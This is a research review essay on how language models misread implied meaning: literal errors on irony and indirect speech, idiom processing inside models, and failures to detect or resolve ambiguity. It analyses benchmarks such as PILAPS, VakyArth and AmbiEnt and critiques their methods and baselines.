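A model trained to look past the literal reading could start to do so even when the literal reading is right. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found signs of this trade-off in general models. Those that tended to interpret idioms figuratively without context did better on figurative uses and worse on literal ones. Among the strongest models the difference was tiny. GPT-5.2 scored 53% on literal uses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which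 had the strongest figurative tendency, scored 51%. The study compared existing models and did not train any to change this tendency, so it can't show that fine-tuning causes the problem.

BRAINTEASER can't show whether a model has learned to distrust every obvious answer, because all its puzzles have a trick and the habit wouldn't lower the model's score. To detect the habit, testers need trick-free riddles, which are known riddles reworded so that the literal reading gives the right answer. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested general models and people on riddles like these, and the people did better. The SemEval competition didn't include any, so its scores don't show whether the puzzle-trained models would have assumed there were tricks where there were none.

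## Taking words at face value

A model that takes words at face value can process every sentence correctly and still miss what the speaker meant. BRAINTEASER is a poor test for this error because its distractors seldom state the literal reading. Benchmarks of implied meaning test it better because many of their items include a literal distractor. Almost all the models in these studies are general-purpose and instruction-tuned, and none of the studies trained them on the test items.

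### How a literal distractor reveals the error

In one of the irony items in Cao and colleagues' *PILAPS*, John finishes a race far ahead of everyone else. His friend laughs and tells him, "You are so slow!" The solver has to say what the friend meant.

| Option | Label | What choosing it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| John is an outstanding runner | Correct | The solver took the remark as a joke |
| John is not a good runner | Literal | The solver took the remark as sincere |
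| John needs new running shoes | Associative | The solver chose something connected with running |
| John needs a new computer | Non-sequitur | The solver guessed, or connected "slow" with computers |

The second option would be right if the friend were sincere, but the result of the race shows that the friend is not. A solver who chooses this option has probably understood "slow" but not used the story. Scoring answers only as right or wrong would not distinguish this mistake from choosing either of the other two wrong options.

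The label describes the option, though, and a model can arrive at that option without taking the words at face value. It might choose "not a good runner" because that is the closest match to "slow", even if nothing in its processing corresponds to judging the friend sincere.

### Literal errors in English and Chinese

Each language's half of *PILAPS* has three parts. The first has 165 written scenarios like the one about the race, taken from an earlier English collection called PragMega. The Chinese versions replace names and culture-specific expressions. The second has 718 short exchanges with an indirect yes or no, from the dataset Ruis and colleagues used. The third has 60 items based on sitcom dialogue, from *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese. Only the sitcom items and 125 of the written scenarios have labels on their distractors, so the error analysis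 covers only those.

The eight instruction-tuned models range from a Llama model with three billion parameters to Gemini-3.5-Flash. Cao and colleagues asked each model for the number of its chosen option, used three wordings of each prompt, and turned off or minimised any built-in reasoning. Across all tasks, the models averaged 66.8% correct in English and 63.5% in Chinese. Gemini scored about 93% in both languages, while the smallest Llama scored 51.1% in English and 36.3% in Chinese.

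On the written scenarios, literal choices made up 78.9% of errors in English and 66.0% in Chinese. The table gives the share for each kind of item, with the number of errors in brackets. The second column is based on the paper's example items.

| Kind of item | Literal options among the wrong ones | English (%) | Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect speech | 1 of 3 | 95.3 (64) | 87.0 (92) |
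| Irony | 1 of 3 | 93.7 (206) | 85.0 (206) |
| Metaphor | 2 of 4 | 88.0 (117) | 73.3 (120) |
| Deceit | 1 of 3 | 76.3 (80) | 61.3 (124) |
| Broken conversational maxims | 1 of 3 | 72.4 (152) | 61.0 (200) |
| Humour | 1 of 4 | 47.8 (186) | 28.1 (199) |
| Average | | 78.9 (805) | 66.0 (941) |

The maxims are rules that the philosopher Paul Grice thought speakers normally follow: be truthful, relevant and clear, and say as much as the listener needs. A speaker who openly breaks one usually does so to imply something. In one item, Lenny asks his date where she lives and she says "I live on the moon", because she doesn't want him to know.

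If errors were spread evenly over the wrong options, about 35% of them would be literal. For every kind of item, the share of literal errors is higher than an even spread would give, though only barely for Chinese humour. Humour is also a doubtful example of taking words at face value, because the solver has to pick the funniest ending to a joke and the "literal" option is a sensible ending that isn't funny.

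In English, literal choices made up a larger share of errors for the two strongest models than for the weakest. Gemini made six errors on these scenarios, all of them literal. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made 42, of which 85.6% were literal, and the smallest Llama made 158, of which 69.4% were. A weak model also makes errors that look like guesses. The Chinese results don't show the same trend.

### People make this error too

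*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) had already used the English scenarios to compare seven models with 374 people. The researchers put the options in five random orders and recorded the probability that each model gave to each option's number. People mostly chose the intended reading, sometimes the literal one and rarely anything else. The largest model, text-davinci-002 from the GPT-3.5 family, showed the same pattern but chose the literal option more often than people did.

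In that study, GPT-2 and the smallest InstructGPT model performed at chance, while two mid-range models, Flan-T5 base and the smaller Tk-Instruct, chose the literal option more often than the correct one. Literal errors therefore seem typical of models that can process the words but don't use the situation enough. Hu and colleagues likewise conclude that the larger models' failures probably don't come from an inability to represent basic meaning.

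Hu and colleagues classify one kind of metaphor option differently from Cao and colleagues. In one example, Bob says that the investors at a company are squirrels collecting nuts. One wrong option says the company hired squirrels, and another says the investors enjoy picking nuts as much as squirrels do. Hu and colleagues describe the second as a figurative reading, and two of their best models preferred such options to fully literal ones. Cao and colleagues count both as literal, so their 88.0% for English metaphors probably includes some mistaken figurative readings.

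Cao and colleagues tested ten native speakers of each language on the sitcom dialogue. The models averaged 49.6% in English and 47.9% in Chinese on these items, much lower than on the written scenarios. People averaged 76.7% and 82.5%. The published percentages let us calculate how many wrong answers people gave and what share of each group's answers were the literal option.

| Items | Literal share of models' errors (%) | Literal share of people's errors (%) | People's wrong answers | Literal choices among all models' answers (%) | Literal choices among all people's answers (%) |
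|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English humour | 37.5 | 20.6 | 68 | 21.9 | 7.0 |
| English irony | 54.3 | 44.8 | about 30 | 24.8 | 6.5 |
| English maxims | 65.2 | 59.5 | 42 | 30.8 | 12.5 |
| Chinese humour | 29.6 | 11.9 | 67 | 17.1 | 4.0 |
| Chinese irony | 75.5 | 15.0 | 20 | 36.0 | 1.5 |
| Chinese maxims | 35.9 | 16.7 | 18 | 18.3 | 1.5 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that models' errors are more literal than people's. The evidence for this is weak for English irony and maxims. People gave roughly 30 wrong answers on English irony, 13 of them literal, and three more literal answers would have closed the gap with the models. The gap for Chinese irony is much too large to dismiss in this way, although people made only 20 errors there, three of them literal. Ten people answered the same 20 items, so one or two confusing items could account for many of those errors.

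The difference is clearer in the last two columns. On English irony, models chose the literal option in about a quarter of their answers, nearly four times as often as people did. On English irony and maxims, then, models differ from people mainly in how often they err. In Chinese, and in English humour, they also make a different mix of errors. These figures are averages over eight models, and Gemini got 95% of the irony items right in both languages, more than the people did.

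### Indic languages and shared failures

*VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, with 8 to 111 billion parameters, on implied meaning in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. For each language, one native speaker wrote the items from scratch, and the whole team reviewed them. The 578 items include multiple-choice questions, an inference task and translations into English. Each prompt contained three worked examples.

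Many items depend on social conventions. When a Hindi speaker answers an invitation with "Let's see, I'll try", she is politely declining, but models predicted that she intended to come. In a Punjabi item, an aunt greets a latecomer by announcing that the VIP is here and the programme can start, and all five models took this as a warm welcome.

Singh and colleagues wrote distractors to state the literal reading. When models answered wrongly on questions with one clearly literal distractor, they chose it 59.1% of the time. An even spread over three distractors would give 33.3%. Singh and colleagues don't report how many wrong answers this covers. They evaluated five models, but their error analysis refers to four without naming them. The missing one may be Command-A, which they left out of a separate check of the translations.

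The inference task had a similar bias. Models received a statement and a hypothesis and had to classify the hypothesis as following from the statement ("entailment"), contradicting it or doing neither. For example, a teacher tells Rahul that he has conquered a fort by passing an exam, a common Hindi exaggeration. A hypothesis that Rahul captured a real fort would contradict what the teacher meant. When the right label was "contradiction", models answered "entailment" 53.8% of the time and "contradiction" only 23.1%.

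Singh and colleagues attribute this to literal reading. But a general preference for the "entailment" label would produce some of the same errors. To separate the two explanations, testers would need to pair plain statements with hypotheses that contradict them, so that a literal reading gives the right label.

All four models failed on 24.7% of the inference items, and on 41.7% of those about social conventions. If the missing model is Command-A, the other four had average accuracies of about 35% to 47%, and they would all have failed on roughly 11% of the items if their failures were unrelated. The models therefore find many of the same items difficult. Singh and colleagues think these items show where models fail to understand implied meaning, regardless of their overall ability. But if all four models overuse "entailment", they will also fail together on items labelled "contradiction".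 Some of the shared failures could also come from a questionable answer key, since each language had only one native-speaking writer.

### Is an even spread a fair baseline?

The 33.3% baseline assumes that a model without the right answer is equally likely to choose any of the three distractors. This baseline is low because some distractors are less plausible than others. In the race item, for example, hardly anyone would seriously consider the new computer. If a solver rules out one distractor as irrelevant and chooses evenly between the other two, 50% of its errors will be literal, and 59.1% is much closer to that than to 33.3%.

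People's errors on the same questions would make a better baseline. On the English maxims items in *PILAPS*, 59.5% of people's errors were literal, almost exactly the share for models in *VakyArth*. The two tests have different questions, so the match may be a coincidence, but a share near 60% can occur without any weakness specific to language models. Singh and colleagues have established that the models' errors lean towards the literal option, but not that models are more literal than native speakers would be.

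Another useful comparison would keep the options but change the story so that the remark is sincere. For instance, John could finish last. A model that chooses "not a good runner" equally often in both versions is not using the story, while one that chooses it more often when John loses is using it at least to some extent.

### Word overlap

Cao and colleagues suggest that models choose literal options because these overlap strongly in meaning with the remark and so stand out when the model is uncertain, but they did not test this. An experiment by Hu and colleagues gives the idea some support. When they scrambled the sentences or the words of each story, their best models still did reasonably well on most tasks, with metaphor as the main exception, so these models can often answer correctly from the words alone.

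Word repetition is a weaker explanation. The literal option in the race item shares no words with "You are so slow!" In one of the deceit items, a boy who has been watching television tells his mother he was "Reading". One wrong option says that he has been reading for some time, and another says that he doesn't want to offend her by not reading the books she gave him. Both repeat the word, but only the first is literal. Hu and colleagues found that when the larger models made mistakes, they tended to choose literal options over distractors based on shared words or associations.

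Overlap in meaning is harder to rule out, because a literal option restates what the remark says at face value. Saying that models choose the literal option because it is close in meaning to the remark is almost the same as saying that they choose it because it is literal. The explanation would be more informative if researchers varied how closely the literal options matched the remark and measured whether the errors changed.

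### Common senses and familiar idioms

Another proposed cause is that the ordinary sense of a word usually appears far more often in training text than a figurative one, so a model might fall back on it. *PILAPS*, *VakyArth* and the study by Hu and colleagues did not vary how common a sense is, so they can't test this directly. Idioms provide an indirect test, because the figurative meaning of an idiom such as "kick the bucket" is common. If frequency matters, models should not need to start from the literal meaning.

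Research on models' internal processing fits this prediction. A language model processes text in layers, each of which updates a vector for every token. In *Anatomy of an Idiom*, Gomes (2025) compared these vectors for "That was a piece of cake", "That was easy" and altered versions such as "That was a slice of cake". By layer 4 of a Gemma model with two billion parameters, the idiom's vector was already much closer to that of "easy" (a similarity of about 0.6) than the altered versions' vectors were (below 0.45). Gomes also found that some attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, helped process several different idioms.

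In *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave a small Llama model unfinished sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so", using 245 idioms that people had judged plausible in their literal sense. Words like "old" and "sick" fit dying, while "angry" and "mad" fit kicking a container. The researchers disabled parts of the model at the idiom by replacing their output with an average. Disabling the early layers made the figurative continuations less likely and the literal ones more likely. In one layer, disabling attention lowered the total probability of the figurative words by 0.30 and raised that of the literal words by 0.16.

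They also traced two routes from the idiom to the predicted word. One passes through the word after the idiom and carries mostly the figurative meaning, while the other goes directly to the prediction and carries mostly the literal meaning. Both meanings therefore remain available, so a model could give a literal answer even after retrieving the figurative meaning. When an earlier sentence made the literal meaning right, the early layers still retrieved the figurative meaning to some extent, and later layers used the context to correct this.

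Metaphors also leave traces inside models. *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) finds that the pattern of updates from layer to layer differs between metaphorical and literal uses, and that literal sentences with more complex meaning or grammar don't produce the same difference. Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026), in *The Geometry of Metaphor*, went further and tried to change models' answers. They had seven instruction-tuned models label simple sentences such as "The welcome is warm" as literal or metaphoric. From the sentences that a model labelled correctly, they calculated its average vector for metaphors, μ_met, and for literal sentences, μ_lit. They then changed the vector h of a sentence that the model had labelled wrongly. To correct a "literal" label, for example, they used

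h + (μ_met − μ_lit)

and for the opposite error they subtracted the difference. This corrected between 54% and 88% of the wrong labels, depending on the model. A second method, which changed only a small part of the vector, corrected between 45% and 91%.

These results don't show that the models had the right reading all along. The researchers had to know the right label to choose the direction of the change, and with only two labels, a large enough change will often produce the other one. The effect was also weaker when the models wrote explanations. Even with a change five times as large, the first method turned only 26% to 52% of literal explanations into metaphorical ones, and 3% to 28% of metaphorical ones into literal ones.

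Given these results, models probably do not always start from the literal meaning. They can favour the figurative meaning of well-known idioms too strongly, and they can treat familiar riddles as having a trick when there is none. But an ironic remark has no stored second meaning. "You are so slow!" means the opposite only because John has just won. When Hu and colleagues removed the stories, accuracy fell most on irony, for people as well as for the three best models, and less on metaphor and indirect speech. Irony depends most on the situation, so the mechanisms found for idioms explain little about why models take ironic remarks literally.

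### Missing cultural knowledge

A model that has never learned a convention may have to rely mostly on the literal words. In a Tamil item from *VakyArth*, a mother tells departing guests, "wet your hands and go", a conventional way of inviting them to stay for a meal. Two models interpreted this as advice about hygiene, and three as an instruction to go home and eat. These errors look more like failures to recognise the expression than a preference for literal readings.

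*PILAPS* also provides evidence that knowing a language and its culture affects accuracy. Models from Chinese developers scored 67.4% in English and 70.7% in Chinese, while the Llama and Gemini models fell from 66.1% in English to 56.3% in Chinese. The difference could come from the languages in the models' training data, though the two groups differ in other ways too.

On the written scenarios, however, the eight models together made 136 more errors in Chinese than in English but 20 fewer literal ones. The additional errors were irrelevant options, loose associations and wrong guesses about what the speaker implied. Limited knowledge of a language seems to make a model's errors more varied, at least when the writers adapt the items to avoid obscure cultural references.

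Training on the relevant languages does not guarantee better results. Singh and colleagues tested Sarvam-105B, which has dedicated training on Indic languages, and it got 77% of the multiple-choice questions right. Gemma-4-31B, a smaller model without that specialisation, got 86%. Accuracy also depended on the script. It was 70.6% with the questions in Latin letters, as in the main test, and 76.5% in the languages' own scripts. Some of the errors in the main test therefore came from the script rather than from anything cultural.

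### Reasoning about the speaker

A model may also have learned the words and the culture but fail to infer why someone would say what they said. Cao and colleagues tested this by having models reason before they answered. They used one set of prompts for general step-by-step reasoning and another for reasoning about the speaker's thoughts, feelings and intentions. In both cases the model first wrote its reasoning, then received the question again with that reasoning attached. The table shows the share of errors that were literal readings, with accuracy in brackets.

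| Items | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning about the speaker's mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written, English | 78.9 (73.5) | 80.4 (74.6) | 73.1 (76.2) |
| Written, Chinese | 66.0 (68.8) | 67.0 (68.4) | 60.4 (70.7) |
| Sitcom, English | 52.4 (49.6) | 54.7 (48.3) | 50.7 (52.9) |
| Sitcom, Chinese | 47.0 (47.9) | 50.9 (49.4) | 46.2 (53.8) |

Reasoning about the speaker lowered the literal share in all four rows, and general reasoning raised it in all four. The changes were small, about one to six percentage points. The literal share can also rise without models making more literal errors. Multiplying the share by the error rate gives a rough estimate of how often models chose the literal option. For the written English items, this was about 21% of all answers without reasoning and 20% with step-by-step reasoning, so the share rose because other errors became rarer. On the sitcom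 items, literal choices became slightly more common.

By the same estimate, reasoning about the speaker reduced literal choices by about three percentage points in every row. On the written English items, a few of the avoided literal choices seem to have become other wrong answers. Cao and colleagues reasonably conclude that a model can reject the literal reading without finding the intended one.

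It is less certain that thinking about minds caused the improvement. Average accuracy was highest, at 68.5%, when Cao and colleagues asked what the speaker meant "beyond the literal meaning" of the words. It was 66.8% for each of the other two wordings and about 65% without reasoning. But the phrase "beyond the literal meaning" also hints that the literal option is wrong. Cao and colleagues report the literal share only for the three wordings together, so the effect of this hint is unknown.

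Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, split the reasoning into separate steps. In one item, you ask Betsy how Alex did in a talent show, and she replies that Danny's performance was excellent. The intended reading is that she doesn't want to talk about Alex's performance. The literal option repeats her words. The researchers had a model judge which of Grice's maxims the reply broke and propose four interpretations, which they then matched to the options. They compared this procedure with asking a single direct question, using both new items and items from Hu and colleagues.

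On average, the procedure roughly doubled the odds of a right answer. GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3.1-8B benefited, but GPT-4o did not. Proposing interpretations without checking any maxims still raised the odds by about 75%. A version with irrelevant checks, such as whether the reply provided evidence that Paris is in France, raised them by slightly less. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from writing down several possible meanings before choosing. Checking the maxims added a smaller amount, and GPT-3.5-turbo did it badly, judging that nearly every reply broke nearly every maxim.

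The reasoning a model does on its own can also make it interpret words more literally. *Entertain, then Cancel* compares how the same models interpret "some" and "or" with different amounts of thinking before the answer. Read literally, "some students passed" doesn't imply that others failed. In 30 of 40 open models, more thinking made the literal reading of at least one of the two words more common. GPT-5 also became more literal, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash and V4-Pro became less literal about "some".

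To find out when the reading changed, the researchers cut off a model's written reasoning at different points and made it answer. Qwen3-8B interpreted "some" as "not all" in 35.8% of cases with no reasoning, 52.0% after 128 tokens and 1.1% at the end. As the reasoning got longer, the model often began checking what the sentence strictly entails. Taking the answer after 128 tokens instead of at the end raised accuracy from 1.2% to 20.5% on new items where the intended reading was "not all" or "not both".

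When the same model reasoned for longer, it got better at other kinds of implied meaning. Its accuracy rose by 10.7 percentage points on figurative language and by 17.5 on one set of indirect answers. In *PILAPS*, step-by-step reasoning helped most with the short yes-or-no exchanges, raising accuracy by 4.5 points. More reasoning seems to help when the model has to connect a remark to its situation, but it seems to make the model more literal when a single word can be treated as a logic problem.

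## Failing to resolve an ambiguous word, pronoun or sentence

To resolve an ambiguity, a model has to notice that the words have a second reading, keep both readings available, and use the context or the answer options to choose between them. It can fail at any of these steps, and a wrong answer often doesn't show which. The distinction between literal and implied meaning doesn't always help either, because both readings of a pronoun can be equally literal.

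### The egg and the floor

In the BRAINTEASER puzzle about dropping a raw egg onto a concrete floor without cracking it, two of the options are to drop the egg gently and to drop it hard. The other two are "No problem, because concrete floors are very hard to crack" and "None of the above". The Mistral-7B model that Panagiotopoulos and colleagues trained on the puzzles chose "None of the above". Its explanation was that concrete easily breaks anything that falls on it, so the egg would need a protective covering.

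This answer makes sense only if "it" means the egg, which neither a gentle nor a hard drop will save. Jiang and colleagues included "None of the above" to represent a solver who can't get past the default reading and gives up. The question presupposes that there is a way, and there is one only if "it" means the floor. The third option even spells out that reading, but the model's explanation uses the same fact, that concrete is hard, to argue that the egg will break.

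The model seems to have missed the floor reading, but its explanation is weak evidence for this because the prompt had the model answer first and explain afterwards. In another example, the explanation contradicted the answer. The question was how a dog tied to a six-metre rope can reach a bone seven metres away. The model correctly chose that the other end of the rope isn't tied to anything, but then wrote that the dog can't reach the bone unless someone unties the rope.

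### Do the options supply the missing context?

Panagiotopoulos and colleagues think the options help a model find the right reading, because accuracy fell when they retrained three encoders to judge each option separately with a "yes" or "no".

| Model | Sentence puzzles, four-way | Sentence puzzles, yes-or-no | Word puzzles, four-way | Word puzzles, yes-or-no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 with Tasksource | 76.7 | 64.2 | 66.6 | 29.2 |
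| RoBERTa-large with WinoGrande | 78.4 | 55.8 | 63.5 | 27.1 |
| BERT with commonsense training | 70.8 | 51.7 | 48.9 | 0.0 |

The published group scores for the yes-or-no models are unusable because they contain an error. They list BERT as solving all three versions of 52.5% of the sentence puzzles, although it solved only 37.5% of the context versions.

Their example about the capital in France doesn't help much. Even on its own, the option "F" suggests the question is about letters, since nobody would offer it as the name of a city. The right option in the egg puzzle also shows which reading is meant, even without the other options.

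The comparison has a more basic problem. Scoring each option separately is also the standard method for four-way training, and according to Ghosal, Majumder and colleagues (2022), in *Two is Better than Many?*, this method is built into the Transformers software library, which Panagiotopoulos and colleagues used. If they used the built-in method, their four-way encoders didn't have the other options as context either.

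The low scores could instead come from the yes-or-no labels. A puzzle with one right option among three produces one "yes" and two "no" labels. If p_i is the model's probability that option i is right and c is the correct option, the usual loss for one puzzle is

−log p_c − sum over the wrong options of log(1 − p_i)

Suppose a model has learned nothing and gives every option the same probability p of being correct. Its loss is then −log p − 2 log(1 − p), which is lowest when p = 1/3. All three probabilities are below one half, so the model rejects every option, which counts as choosing "None of the above". That answer is never correct in the word-puzzle test set, so the model would score zero, as BERT did. A model that lacked context and guessed would still get some items right.

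A model that has learned something can fail in the same way. If it gives the right option a probability of 0.45 and the others 0.30 and 0.20, it has ranked them correctly but still labels all three "no". This can't happen in four-way training, because the highest-scoring option is always selected.

Ghosal and colleagues show how much the decision rule can affect accuracy. Their yes-or-no models labelled each option "yes" or "no", and the option with the highest probability of "yes" was taken as the answer. Under this rule, yes-or-no training did about as well as the standard method. With DeBERTa-large, it scored between 2.1 points lower and 2.9 points higher on twelve validation sets. On CommonsenseQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with five options, the yes-or-no model chose the correct option 83.3% of the time. But it labelled all five options correctly for only 52.7% of questions,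 and for 17.7% it labelled every option "no".

That is a drop of 31 points with the same model and the same available context, close to DeBERTa's 37-point drop on word puzzles. The two drops aren't strictly comparable, because Panagiotopoulos and colleagues don't say how they scored a puzzle when the model output "yes" for two options. They also had only a few hundred training puzzles, so their models are more likely to have learned too little to output "yes" with confidence.

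Comparing options during training seems to help a little when the options are very similar. The standard method scored about two or three points higher on two datasets whose right and wrong options were worded almost identically. Some word puzzles have options like "The letter T", "The letter A" and "The letter U". *LLM Distillation for Efficient Few-Shot Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2024) also reports that models trained on multiple choice judged single answers better than models trained on yes-or-no labels, when another model had generated the training data for both. The advantage must have come from training, since the models judged one answer at a time in the test.

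The fall in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that options supply missing context. A better test would use the same yes-or-no models but choose the option with the highest probability. If this restored most of the lost accuracy, the decision rule would be the cause.

General models choose well between readings when the options list them and the context shows which one is meant. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, gave models a word in its context and a list of dictionary senses. The strongest models got about 95% right, and the best got 95.6%. With the list, a model doesn't have to think of the second sense itself. The researchers call these scores a ceiling on what models could do without the list. On the hardest items, three professional lexicographers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement),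 and they agreed more when similar senses were merged.

### Noticing that there are two readings

Researchers have tested ambiguity detection mostly on general instruction-tuned models, often by asking them whether a sentence is ambiguous. An early benchmark, AmbiEnt, from *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023), instead pairs a premise with a hypothesis in each item, and an ambiguous item can have more than one correct label. For example, "We finally reached the bank" implies that the speakers are beside a river in one reading but not in the other. The benchmark also includes a rewritten sentence for each reading. Crowdworkers could reliably tell the readings apart, but the models of the time showed little sensitivity to them.

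*Correct-Detect* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on 62 ambiguous and 62 clear items from AmbiEnt. When the prompt told them to answer "Ambiguous" where appropriate, neither model detected any of the ambiguous items. A prompt that asked them to stop and consider whether there was enough context raised detection to 21% for GPT-4o and 2% for Llama.

Their main experiment used pronouns, and it shows why a detection rate means little by itself. In "Matthew told Joshua that the client bored him", "him" could be either man. In "William told Joshua that the saleswoman visited him", the wording favours one of them. The table shows how often models and people flagged the ambiguous sentences and resolved the clear ones. The margin, calculated from the published figures, is the share of ambiguous sentences flagged minus the share of clear sentences not resolved.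 A model that called every sentence ambiguous would have a perfect detection rate but a margin of zero.

| Who answered, and how | Ambiguous sentences flagged (%) | Clear sentences resolved (%) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain question | 22.9 | 87.7 | 11 |
| GPT-4o, asked if there is enough context | 89.7 | 37.3 | 27 |
| GPT-4o, asked if "the ambiguity here" can be resolved | 99.6 | 5.2 | 5 |
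| Llama 3.1, plain question | 3.7 | 90.3 | −6 |
| Llama 3.1, step-by-step reasoning | 75.2 | 42.9 | 18 |
| o3, asked if there is enough context | 84.5 | 36.0 | 21 |
| People, "probably" counts as resolved | 78.5 | 76.8 | 55 |
| People, only "definitely" counts as resolved | 78.5 | 50.9 | 29 |

GPT-4o flagged nearly every ambiguous sentence when told that there was an ambiguity, but it then resolved almost none of the clear ones. Shore and colleagues conclude that models can resolve pronouns or detect ambiguity but, unlike people, can't do both at once.

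Much of the human advantage depends on the scoring. People chose from five answers, from "definitely" the first person to "definitely" the second, with "mostly ambiguous" in the middle. An answer of "probably" counted as detecting the ambiguity in an ambiguous sentence, but as resolving the pronoun correctly in a clear one. If "probably" counts as calling the sentence ambiguous in both cases, people's margin falls to 29, about the same as GPT-4o's best. The clear sentences also only lean towards one person, so calling them ambiguous can be reasonable.

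Shore and colleagues also gave the models the same five graded answers to choose from. People's choices shifted strongly towards "mostly ambiguous" when the sentence was ambiguous. GPT-4o's shifted only slightly and Llama's hardly at all.

Models also struggle with ambiguous sentence structure. In *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 open models whether Chinese sentences were ambiguous. In English, "saw the child with a telescope" is ambiguous because either the child or the person watching may have the telescope, whereas "saw the child with a bag" has one natural reading. Accuracy ranged from 43% to 63%, but always answering "no" would have scored 58%. Two models scored almost exactly what they would have scored by always answering "yes". When the models had to choose the more ambiguous of two sentences, which removes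 any benefit from always saying "yes" or "no", they scored between 51% and 56%. Step-by-step reasoning improved the results in most cases.

Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *Trick or Neat*, also found a bias towards "yes" in instruction-tuned models with about seven billion parameters. In "The man saw the woman with the telescope", they replaced "telescope" with "binoculars", which keeps the ambiguity, or "book", which removes it. The models were right on 36% to 53% of sentences of this kind, about half of which were ambiguous. Gemma scored highest, and it almost always said "yes".

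The researchers then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the models' internal vectors for 142 variants of the telescope sentence. It identified the ambiguous ones with about 90% accuracy, which suggests that the models have the relevant information but don't use it in their answers. But the probe, which worked best on the vectors for the last noun and the final punctuation mark, may have learned only to recognise nouns for things you can see through. A test on unrelated ambiguous sentences would show whether it had learned anything more general.

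Models make the opposite error with puns, finding a second meaning that isn't there. In *Pun Unintended* (2025), models averaged over 83% accuracy at detecting puns in existing benchmarks. Accuracy dropped by 15% on new examples built on common pun patterns, and by 50% on sentences altered to merely resemble puns. The models had relied partly on similarity to familiar puns.

Quantifier scope is ambiguous in sentences such as "Every student read a book", since the students may have read the same book or different ones. Karamolegkou and colleagues cite a 2024 dataset of 1,000 such sentences, on which models showed some sensitivity to the two meanings. Together with the probe results, this suggests that a model can process a difference in meaning without reporting it when asked.

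### Keeping both readings available

A model can represent a second reading of a sentence without mentioning it. Some of the evidence comes from garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong analysis. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the deer first seems to be what the man hunted. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) found that internal features for both analyses were active while such a sentence was still ambiguous. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) tested 24 models and reported that traces of the rejected analysis still influence predictions after the sentence has ended.

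Instruction tuning may make models commit to one reading of an ambiguous sentence sooner. Mo and colleagues had models translate ambiguous Chinese sentences into English repeatedly and measured how much the translations varied in meaning. Models that had only been pretrained produced a wider range of meanings in some cases, while instruction-tuned versions more often settled on one. Settling on one meaning is useful when the context shows which is intended, but otherwise it hides the ambiguity.

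Newer and much stronger models also settle on one meaning too early. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 236 questions written mostly by linguists and literary scholars. In one, a speaker says there is a lot of backstory to explain, the listener replies, "Drop the lore man," and the model has to say what the reply implies. "Drop" could mean to share the backstory or to leave it out, and a full answer has to give both meanings.

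DeepSeek R1 interpreted the listener as impatient and not wanting to hear the backstory, while Gemini 3.1 Pro interpreted the listener as friendly and wanting to hear everything. Gemini's response mentioned the other meaning of "drop" but dismissed it, so the model had detected the ambiguity and resolved it without enough evidence.

In another LALA item, a model gave an ambiguous word a second meaning, but the wrong one. Rob, who is wearing a bright blue shirt, gives Jane a gardener's phone number from memory. She asks where he got "this number", and he says he picked it up in a vintage shop. The joke is that "number" can also mean an eye-catching piece of clothing. In GPT-OSS 120B's explanation, Rob had bought a record and was giving Jane the track number of a song about a gardener. Mo and colleagues found related patterns in one model's written reasoning about Chinese sentences and named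 them ambiguity blindness, misattribution and premature resolution.

LALA uses open-ended questions, so we can't tell from its results how these models would answer if given options that spelled out both meanings. Ambiguity isn't one of its 27 categories, so it has no separate score. The highest overall score, Claude Fable 5's 72.3%, covers everything from logic to literary style. The question about the reply asks what the listener is "implicitly saying", which suggests a single interpretation, so some of the failure may come from the wording.

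### When no answer should win

Some ambiguities can't be resolved from the information given. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines F(c, q) as the set of answers that a context c supports for a question q. The question is answerable if F(c, q) contains exactly one answer, and underspecified otherwise.

*It Depends* (2025) uses pairs of passages that differ in whether common sense can resolve a pronoun. After a passage about a helicopter and a drum, "it" in "Why can it fly?" must be the helicopter. If the passage also mentions an owl, "it" could be either the helicopter or the owl. The answer options may still leave only one right answer. If they are "It has rotors" and "It has strings", only the first fits something that flies. But if they are "It has rotors" and "It has wings", both are right, each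 for a different reading. The model should then ask which is meant or decline to answer, but it can do neither if it must pick an option. Whether its pick is marked right depends on which reading the test's author had in mind, so the error may be in the answer key.

A model isn't always wrong to choose one meaning. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model settles on one of several legitimate meanings, but it acknowledges that models often have to choose one to be useful.

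Even when models can ask for clarification, they seldom do. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models from the GPT, Claude and Qwen families 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. One was "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When asked to answer the questions, they typically did so more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, in up to about 5% of their responses to ambiguous questions. The instruction to answer directly probably discouraged models from asking, so they may ask more often in ordinary conversation.

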